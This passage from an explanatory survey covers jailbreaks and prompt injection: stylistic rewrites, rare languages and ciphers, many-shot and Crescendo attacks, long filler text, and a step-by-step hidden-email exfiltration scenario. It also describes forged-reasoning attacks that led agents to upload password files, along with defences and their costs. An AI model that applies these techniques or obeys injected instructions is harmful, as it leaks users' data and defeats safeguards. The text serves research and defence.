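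Many newer models still comply with harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests rewritten in forms such as a theological debate, an administrative document or a rambling memoir. Direct requests succeeded about 4% of the time and rewritten ones about 55%. The success rate for rewritten requests was 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30% on GPT-5.4 and 73% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

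These figures reflect more than style, because each rewritten prompt also hid its goal inside a task such as interpreting the text, which makes it partly an attack through meaning. None of the five styles was verse. The judge models were also instructed to count any doubtful reply as unsafe, which probably raised the rates somewhat.

### Rare languages

Translating a request used to be one of the simplest ways to get past a refusal. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in languages with little training text, compared with less than 15% in widely used ones.

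This gap has nearly disappeared in leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older language test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within 1% of the rate in languages such as English and Chinese. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that English was the least safe language overall, 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the rarer ones, although GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese. Only 2.2% of the responses showed incomprehension, so failure to understand the requests does not by itself explain why models were safer in the rarer languages.

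Some smaller open models still refuse harmful requests less often in rare languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless requests can produce distinguishable internal activity in such models, even in languages where they rarely refuse. The researchers took the pattern of activity linked to refusal in widely used languages and added it to Qwen2.5-7B while it processed rarer ones. The model then refused more harmful requests, so it had evidently been detecting the harm but not refusing.

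Poor translation can make a model look safer than it is. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), translating a harmful prompt no longer worked well on its own, but translated conversations over several turns did. These conversations drew harmful replies 77% of the time when humans translated them and 60% when software did. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which were already old by then.

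### Ciphers

In a simple cipher, each letter becomes the next one in the alphabet, so "ending" becomes "foejoh". Encoded requests work only on a model that can decode them, and they are Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization. A weak model may be safe only because it cannot follow the instructions, as *JailMeter* (2026) found when it reran 11 older jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) notes that ciphers and rare languages probably also lower the quality of the answers, but could become more dangerous as models get better at handling them.

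So far, refusals in leading models have improved as fast as the attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance to cipher attacks out of 100. Claude 4.5 scored 99.9, GPT-5 96.8 and Gemini 3 96.2, while the older GPT-4o scored 64.9 and DeepSeek-R1 61.1.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested two newer Claude models by applying six fixed disguises to each of 7,826 harmful requests. The disguises included letter ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, and base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Out of 46,956 attempts, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. No single disguise could therefore have worked on more than about 1% of the requests.

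### Misspellings and unusual tokens

A misspelling changes the tokens a model receives. A tokenizer that stores "murderer" as one token may break "murdurer" into several fragments, and the model has to recognise the word from pieces that rarely appeared together in training. Spaces or hyphens inside a word have a similar effect. Someone who runs an open model can keep the normal spelling but enter "ending" as the two tokens "end" and "ing".

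These tricks work especially well against simple filters. If the bookshop's software blocks any reply that contains the murderer's name, the customer can ask for the name with a dash after each letter. The filter finds no match, but she can still read the name. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, analysed a 2024 contest in which attackers faced models protected by written instructions, a filter program and a second language model. Four kinds of attack got through, including splitting words and writing them as character codes.

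One countermeasure is to normalise the text by decoding character codes and rejoining split words before the filter checks it. This works only for disguises the programmer anticipated. The low success rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are for requests split into pieces, not misspellings, so they do not show whether typos still affect refusals in current models.

### Would more varied training data help?

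Shaib and colleagues recommend training data in which each subject appears in many different sentence patterns. In the geography example, if the template were as common in geography as in other subjects, 2% of the prompts that used it would be about geography, the same share as among all prompts. The template would then not help the model identify geography prompts. The researchers did not test this remedy.

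Murray and colleagues tested narrower repairs by training versions of Tülu with fewer questions about false inventions, or with added questions about real ones in the same format. Both changes made the model less likely to deny true facts, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of harmful requests written in the past tense, mixed with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the success rate of the past-tense attack fell from 74% to 0%. But the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests.

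Varying the sentence structure in training data may not help by itself. *Less is Enough* (2026) compared artificial training sets for detecting toxic text. Sets with more varied sequences of parts of speech tended to produce worse detectors (a correlation of −0.66), while coverage of the features that mattered for the task had a correlation of 0.93 with performance. Shaib and colleagues want variety within each subject and had a different task in mind, so this result does not refute them. But it suggests that developers should add examples that break a particular false association, as Murray and colleagues did, instead of just mixing in more kinds of sentences. Developers have to find the association first, and an attacker can pick a style that nobody has checked.

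## Attacks that work by accumulating context

A customer can try to get a bookshop's chatbot to give away a novel's ending, which it normally refuses to do, without disguising the request. She pastes in twenty questions about other novels, each with an answer that gives away the ending, and then adds her own question. The pasted text makes the chatbot more likely to answer than refuse. Other attackers lead a conversation towards the request in small steps, or surround it with pages of harmless text.

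### Hundreds of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts containing up to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They had a model without safety training write the examples as question-and-answer pairs. They then shuffled the pairs, laid them out as a conversation and added the request they wanted answered. The target model received all this as a single prompt, so it had written none of the earlier "replies" itself. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, but 256 worked consistently.

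The attack needs a long context window. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers. A year later some windows held a million tokens.

The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

*P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after *n* examples, and the left side averages its negative logarithm over many requests. A smaller average means a more successful attack. *C* sets how hard the attack is at the start, α sets how quickly extra examples help, and *K* is the lower limit, however many examples are added.

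If *C* is 10, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0, each fourfold increase in examples halves the left side. The probability of the harmful reply is about 0.005% after one example, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256. With only a few examples, the attack seems not to work at all even though the probability is rising, which is why Anil and colleagues tracked probabilities instead of just counting successes.

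Learning from harmless examples, on tasks such as trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of law. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to a bad pattern. If so, developers would struggle to remove the vulnerability without weakening the model's ability to learn from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples than smaller ones and were easier to jailbreak this way.

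Safety training raised *C* but left α about the same. If training doubles *C* in the example above, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, and a longer context window can hold them.

Part of the original team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and got similar results. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Panickssery also worked on the original study.

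Adding examples does not always make the attack more successful, though. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) attacked Llama-3.1-8B with 520 harmful requests and succeeded 32% of the time with 32 examples, 45% with 64 and 42% with 128. They suggest that models of this size may lose track of very long inputs, or that Meta's safety training may have included many-shot attacks of particular lengths. The drop is consistent with Ackerman and Panickssery's power law, which describes probabilities rather than counts of harmful replies and covers at most 48 examples. But it shows that the law cannot safely be extended to every length and every model.

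### Adding up the evidence

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, explain the attack with Bayes' rule. They treat a model as if it had two modes, a harmful one that tends to comply with harmful requests and a safe one that tends to refuse. Each example in the context is evidence about which mode is in operation. With *h* for the harmful mode, *s* for the safe one and *dᵢ* for the examples, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

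$$\log\frac{P(h \mid d_1,\dots,d_k)}{P(s \mid d_1,\dots,d_k)} = \log\frac{P(h)}{P(s)} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{P(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1},h)}{P(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1},s)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which safety training makes very negative. Each later term corresponds to one more example and measures how much better the harmful mode predicts that example than the safe mode does.

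Suppose the prior odds of the harmful mode are one in a million, which has a natural logarithm of −13.8. If each example is about 1.22 times as likely under the harmful mode as otherwise, it adds 0.2 to the log odds, and the odds become even after 13.8 / 0.2 = 69 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the harmful mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | −3.8 | 2% |
| 69 | 0.0 | 50% |
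| 90 | 4.2 | 98.5% |

By the same arithmetic, training delays the attack without stopping it. If training made the harmful mode a thousand times rarer, the prior would fall to −20.7, but the attacker would need only about 104 examples instead of 69.

This calculation assumes that every example adds new evidence. A second spoiler about a novel by the same author gives the chatbot less evidence than the first did, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty for each pair of similar examples. If every pair overlaps by 0.001, the 2,346 pairs among 69 examples reduce the total by about 2.3, and the attacker needs 89 examples instead. If the overlap is 0.002, the total peaks at about 10.1 after 100 examples and never reaches 13.8. Beyond that point, the formula implies that extra examples help the defender, which is hard to believe, so the penalty can only be a rough correction.

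The researchers tested these predictions on seven models that accept both text and images. With text attacks, going from no examples to twelve raised the success rate from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5. More varied examples also worked better. On GPT-5.4, eight examples from a single category of harm succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 42% for eight examples from eight categories. Spreading the examples over several turns of a conversation made little difference. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, eight examples succeeded 47% of the time across turns and 53% in one prompt.

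The results for GPT-5.4 also suggest that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful mode, the first four examples add about 0.31 each to the log-odds and the next eight add about 0.10 each. This decline fits redundancy among the examples better than a constant 0.2 per example would.

Earlier studies disagree about whether many-shot attacks work better when the examples cover varied topics. Anil and colleagues found that examples about discrimination alone could not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, while examples from every category except deception could. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent benefit from mixing topics. They took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Kim and Lee's team suspects that unfamiliar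 examples may matter more than varied ones.

### Movement inside the model

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes how examples of compliance change a model's internal activity. The researchers recorded the activity in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of a harmful request and plotted it on a two-dimensional map that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After one example, the request was in the harmful region and the models refused it. As the number of examples rose to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the request moved steadily to the harmless side.

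Chen and colleagues compare this to fine-tuning. Training a model on harmful examples would change its weights, and so also its internal activity when it reads a request. They argue that reading the examples shifts the activity in roughly the same direction, even though the weights stay fixed and the shift disappears with the context. In their approximation, the shift in the activity *Z* for a request *x* after *N* examples is

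$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

where θ stands for the weights, *Lᵢ* is the loss on example *i* and η is the size of the imagined training step. The formula assumes small steps, and it averages over the examples, so it cannot by itself explain why 16 examples move the request further than one. The map is better evidence than the derivation.

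This account and the Bayesian one are mostly compatible. Zhang and colleagues describe how the odds of compliance change, and Chen and colleagues describe something in the network that could implement that change. If a model represents the odds as a position along a line, each example of compliance can move the position a little further, and an example of a refusal can move it back.

The two accounts differ over the order of the text. In the simple Bayesian sum, an example adds the same amount wherever it appears. But when Chen and colleagues added a single refused request to a many-shot attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the effect depended heavily on its position. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refused request, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. Giving recent text more weight could repair the Bayesian account, but the equation above does not predict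 how much more. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites separate evidence that false or harmful examples take effect late in a model's layers, through attention components that copy misleading context. A complete account would have to connect those components to both the odds and the drift.

### Gradual escalation

Many-shot jailbreaking requires a long fake conversation, but chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users write the model's replies. An attacker can instead get the model to write the earlier replies itself.

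The bookshop's customer might start by asking how detective novels mislead their readers. She then asks which of those tricks this novel uses, which suspects the trick makes look guilty, and who is left once the reader recognises it. Each question builds on the chatbot's last answer and goes slightly further. By the end she knows who the murderer is without having asked for the ending.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) calls this method Crescendo. The researchers tried it by hand on seven models with ten forbidden tasks each, allowing up to four attempts per task. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations, though a separate filter caught the output in two of those 69. When a model refused a question, the researchers usually edited the question and sent it again, so the refusal did not stay in the context. In another test, a model complied with the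 final request 99.99% of the time after the preceding step, but only 36.2% when they left that step out.

Russinovich and colleagues attribute the effect to models' tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text the models wrote themselves. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Meincke and colleagues measured a similar effect in GPT-4o mini, which always gave the user the harsher insult after first giving a mild one.

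A long conversation also gives the attacker more attempts and fills the window with more text, and either might explain why escalation succeeds. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) separated these factors in controlled comparisons and found that the deliberate ordering of requests mattered more than matching increases in context length or the number of queries. Escalation therefore probably doesn't work through repeated attempts alone.

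Attacks spread over several messages can get past training that works well against single messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful replies. An automated attacker had up to ten turns and could take back up to ten refused messages. A scoring model counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, but it did not always apply the researchers' definition of success correctly, so they repeated five attacks by hand to check that the weakness was real.

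On larger models, escalation has worked much better than many-shot attacks with a moderate number of examples. Without any added defence, Chen and colleagues' version of Crescendo succeeded on 46% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 57% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many-shot attacks with 32 examples succeeded on about 10% of requests with either model.

An attacker can also split a task over several separate conversations and combine the answers outside the model. Li and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads one message at a time, or even one whole conversation, may then detect nothing wrong. It would have to link the conversations, which is difficult if the attacker uses different accounts.

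### Long harmless text and the position of the request

Examples and earlier replies show the model a pattern of compliance. Text without this pattern can also weaken refusals. For example, the bookshop's customer could ask for the ending and then paste in fifty pages on the history of detective fiction.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested this with 80 harmful requests from HarmBench. They had a small model write harmless passages about keywords from each request, and put the request before the passages. Lengthening the text changed the success rate as follows:

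| Model | Without long text | With long text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Mistral refused requests less often as the context grew, but it also got worse at carrying them out, so the attack became no more effective.

The position of the request made a large difference. In prompts of about 20,000 tokens, Llama and Qwen gave harmful answers most often when the request came first. Llama became steadily safer as the request moved towards the end. Qwen gave harmful answers least often when the request was around the first quarter or the middle, apparently because it overlooked the request there, since it seldom refused but also seldom did what the attacker wanted. A browser agent built on GPT-4o also complied more often when the request came first.

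Shah and colleagues suggest that in safety training, refusals mostly come directly after harmful requests, so a prompt with thousands of harmless tokens between the request and the reply looks unlike the training data. They recommend that developers place the user's request at the end of the prompt, which is free and did not reduce the models' general ability.

The evidence is mixed on whether the content of the filler matters. Shah and colleagues found that random web code worked much less well than text related to the request. Kim and colleagues found that almost any filler worked, after testing windows of up to 128,000 tokens filled with harmful examples, harmless examples, a single example repeated hundreds of times, or placeholder Latin text. Harmless examples did at least as well as harmful ones on Llama models, and the total length mattered more than whether the window held 128, 512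 or 2,048 examples.

The Bayesian account has trouble explaining those results. An answer to a question about cooking is about equally likely in either mode, so it should barely change the odds, and dummy Latin shouldn't change them at all. But Kim and colleagues began the prompts in their main tests with an instruction to misbehave. With an ordinary instruction, the attacks mostly failed until the window was nearly full. The filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to an existing instruction rather than persuaded them to comply. The success rate also rose, fell and rose again as the context grew, which neither steadily accumulating evidence nor steady drift would produce.

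### Drift in stated beliefs

A long context can also change a model's stated beliefs, without any forbidden request. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after giving them something to discuss or read. They recorded both stated beliefs and behaviour, such as a model's stated view on veganism and the restaurant it then chose with a tool.

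The discussions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions on which models tend to disagree. In each, two models debated an issue or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The reading covered 51 political questions. The model either read documents of up to 80,000 words or found its own sources. The table shows how often the models' answers and actions changed. The persuasion row is for arguments based on information.

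| Activity | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | Claude Sonnet 4, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Grok 4 changed most after reading, shifting on 27.2% of the political questions. In the persuasion tests, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing throughout the conversation. When the researchers varied the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while any shift from progressive texts tended to appear early.

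The discussions and the reading covered different questions, so the table does not show that debate has a stronger effect than reading. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It is also reasonable for a model to change its answer after a good argument. The risk is that a user who relies on an assistant's judgment may not know what it has read in the meantime, particularly if it stores memories between conversations. An adversary who supplies that reading could influence a recommendation without asking the model to break any rule.

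### Countermeasures and what they cost

Ackerman and Panickssery got better results from fine-tuning than Anil and colleagues had. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite reply. After training, the attack almost never worked with as many examples as would reliably fit in the window, usually 48. On a test in which the examples insult the user, the slope of the power law went from −0.013 to about zero, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker.

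The length of the training attacks may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested with up to 48. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore did not test their defence against attacks longer than those in its training. On one set of harmful questions the slope stayed negative, and they estimated that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before, so the defence did not make it overcautious. However, fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights.

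Input sanitization removes genuine role tags from the user's text, so the attacker must label the fake turns with invented ones. It requires no training, and in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests it alone stopped the jailbreaks on three of four datasets. Anil and colleagues, however, found that changing the labels did not substantially alter the slope on Claude 2.0 and seemed to make the attack more effective. As the examples accumulated, the model's internal representation of the substitute labels also came to resemble that of the real tags, the kind of role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe.

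Other defences add text to the prompt. Their results suggest that the added text works best near the end:

| Added text | Position | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of refusals (Anil and colleagues) | Start | Claude 2.0 | 61% → 54% |
| A safety reminder, against 128 examples (Ma and colleagues) | Start | Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 44% |
| Warnings about jailbreaks (Anil and colleagues) | Start and end | Claude 2.0 | 61% → 2% |
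| Safe examples, added only to doubtful prompts (Zhang and colleagues) | Just before the request | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 24% |
| One refused request (Chen and colleagues) | After the request | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% |

The studies differ in their attacks and models, so only the test by Chen and colleagues isolates the effect of position. Their appended example also reduced Crescendo's success rate to 0% on all four models they tested. It added about 0.05 seconds to a long prompt and barely affected scores on ordinary tasks. Llama's needless refusals on one test rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

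Their explanation for this success is doubtful. They say that the added example pulls the representation of the harmful request back towards refusal. But in models like these, each token can draw only on the text before it, so an example placed after the request can affect later computation but not how the model represented the request itself. A simpler possibility is that a refusal just before the reply makes another refusal likely, although the model would still need to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the added example could also try to counteract it in advance, for instance by telling the model to ignore the last exchange.

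With Zhang and colleagues' method, adding eight safe examples to every prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to about 70.3. A separate detector that limited the examples to doubtful prompts, and refused clearly harmful ones outright, kept the score at 71.5 and stopped more attacks. About a quarter of attacks still succeeded, and the researchers say that highly varied examples and attacks adapted to the defence remain difficult.

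## Instructions hidden in what the model reads

A stranger who wants something from Maria's mailbox cannot type into her email assistant, but can send her an email containing instructions for the assistant. If the assistant reads the email and follows the instructions, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection.

### From a translation trick to a security problem

The weakness came to light in 2022 in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report to OpenAI to 3 May. The public learned of it in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a joke instead, and GPT-3 printed the joke. It printed the joke again after Goodside added a warning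 that the text might contain such tricks.

Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Within a week, Twitter users were trying it on a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They got the bot to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president. The AI Incident Database now lists the episode. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied both kinds of result in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, calling the first prompt leaking and the second goal hijacking.

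Willison first hoped that OpenAI would let programmers send instructions and data separately, as databases do. But GPT-3 already had a version with separate fields for the two, and it followed instructions in the data field too. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted to having no idea how to stop it reliably. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

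In these early cases, the attacker typed the text into the product. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues instead hid instructions in a web page that Microsoft's Bing Chat would read, and the chatbot then tried to get personal details from its user. They called this indirect prompt injection and warned that attackers could use it to steal data and that it could spread from one assistant to another.

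### One attack from start to finish

Suppose the stranger sends Maria a quote for tiling her bathroom. The quote contains an instruction below the prices, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoice to an outside address.

1. Maria's mail program shows her only the quote. The assistant will receive the text without its colours, so the hidden sentence looks like any other.
2. On Friday Maria asks which tradespeople have written this week. The software searches her mailbox and adds the stranger's email to the context window under a tool tag.
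3. The model treats the hidden sentence as a request from Maria.
4. It outputs a command to forward the invoice, and the software carries this out.
5. The stranger receives the roofer's invoice, with Maria's address and the price of her roof. Maria gets a correct list of tradespeople and notices nothing.

The attack fails if any step fails. Suppose the stranger writes to 10,000 people with the same assistant, the email turns up in a search for 20% of them, the model obeys 5% of the time, and half the users have let the assistant send mail without asking. The expected number of victims is

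$$10{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.50 = 50$$

A model that ignores 95% of injections can still be worth attacking, because emails cost almost nothing to send. The third step depends on the model, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tries to explain that step. The others depend on ordinary software and on what the user has permitted.

### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

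To test whether models rely more on how text sounds than on its role tag, Ye and colleagues needed to measure the role a model assigns to text internally, regardless of its output.

A role probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity at one token and estimates which role the token belongs to. Training a probe on ordinary conversations would not work, because the style of the text there always matches its role tag. Text under a user tag also sounds like a user, so nobody could tell whether the probe had learned to detect the tag or the style.

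Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. A passage about harbour cranes, for instance, would appear five times with exactly the same words. Only the tags differed, so the probe could learn only what the tags do to the model's activity. With *h* for the activity at a token, such a probe gives role *r* the probability

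$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_s \exp(w_s \cdot h + b_s)}$$

where training sets the weights *w* and constants *b*, and the sum runs over the five roles. The researchers call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the same measure for the user and tool roles.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gave advice on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% on CoTness, while the user's questions scored 3% and the replies 5%. So the probe worked on real dialogue, which it had never seen in training. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had pasted it in, the reasoning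 scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

The probe had learned only from tags, yet it responded to the style of the text even when the tag contradicted that style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same internal signal for text that is tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict.

The most important result for Maria concerns text that sounds like a user wrote it but arrives through a tool. The researchers sampled 200 real conversations and tested four open models. If the models identified the source of text by its tags alone, Userness in the middle column would be near zero and Toolness near 100%.

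| Model | Userness, correct user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The score depends on position as well as style. Text at the start of the window scores high as system text, and the score falls steadily after that, even if the researchers insert new system tags. This could explain why instructions near the end of a long system prompt tend to have less authority.

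### From confusion to successful attacks

If a model trusts any text that sounds like its own reasoning, an attacker should be able to manipulate it by imitating that reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests. To each request, they added a paragraph that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of the requests without the paragraph and about 60% with it.

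The forged reasoning worked 60% of the time when it was absurd and 63% when it was plausible, so the models' compliance evidently depended little on the quality of the argument. One absurd reason was that the model could help because the user was wearing a green shirt.

The researchers then had another model rewrite the forgeries in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but dropping the style. Success fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness from 79% to 29%. In a test of smaller changes on gpt-oss-20b, smoothing out the clipped, fragmentary syntax alone cut success to 26%, and replacing only the phrase "The user" cut it to 42%. The probe was also sensitive to whether a space came before "The". This model's reasoning often opens with "The" directly after a tag, and that token, with no space before it, raised CoTness, while the mid-sentence "The" did not.

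Forged reasoning also worked on agents. The researchers gave an agent Wikipedia pages to summarise and hid in them a command to upload a file of passwords and keys. The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded 56–70% of the time across the models. In the published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

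These attacks rely on a forged monologue, which most real injections do not contain, so the last experiment used ordinary injections. The researchers wrote 212 wrappers for one command to upload the file. Some wrappers labeled the text as coming from the user, and others imitated the chat format of a different model. The researchers measured Userness only on the command, which was worded the same every time, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

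Wrappers with a statement that they came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. So a plain statement about who is speaking can have some of the same effect as a tag.

### How far the explanation goes

The experiment on style is the best evidence that confusion causes attacks to succeed, since the argument stayed the same while the style and the outcome changed. Rewriting may also have made the text less forceful, but the absurd reasons suggest that the force of the argument mattered little. The 1,000 agent attempts are weaker evidence of cause, because a claim to speak for the user could raise Userness and separately make obedience more likely. However, Userness still predicted success among wrappers that made the same claim.

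The probes covered only four open models with 20 to 120 billion weights, and outside researchers can't apply them to closed models such as GPT-5. A linear probe measures only certain directions in the model's activity, so tags and style could leave separate traces that both register there, and later layers might still tell them apart.

The results also show that confusing the model about who is speaking is not enough for an attack to succeed. On gpt-oss-120b, text that sounded like a user scored 85% on Userness under a tool tag, yet the plain injection almost never worked. Ye and colleagues put this down to memorisation, meaning that the model has learned in training to recognise a suspicious request for a password file, whoever seems to be asking. They expect such defences to fail against attacks that look new.

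In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a different account, in which the model's hidden states encode the attack but the model does not act on that information. They trained probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen result with an injection scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On attacks, tasks and instructions that were new to the probes, the best probe for each model scored between 0.93 and 0.98.

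Yet the models often followed the injected instructions. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a breakdown for Qwen3-8B of 634 turns in which Dong and colleagues' probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of these turns, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not discuss the risk. Adding a short reminder to the start of the model's reasoning cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to about 3%, so the model could act on the risk when reminded of it.

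The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ye and colleagues measured activity on the injected words themselves, while Dong and colleagues measured it just before the model replied. A model could represent the command as user text and also carry a signal that something in the tool result is odd. Dong and colleagues' evidence still challenges the view that the failure is purely one of perception.

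Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. They scored successful and unsuccessful attacks separately, because a signal that detects an injection may be poor at predicting whether it will work.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
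|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| A probe for the presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, role confusion was higher in successful attacks than in failed ones, as Ye and colleagues' theory predicts, but attention distinguished the two better. A model has to draw on the injected text to obey it, so attention may be closer to the act of obeying. The experiment was also not quite a fair test of role confusion, because Gupta and Tembey placed the task and the outside text in the same user message and measured how much the outside text resembled a system message rather than a user message.

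### Do models separate instructions from data?

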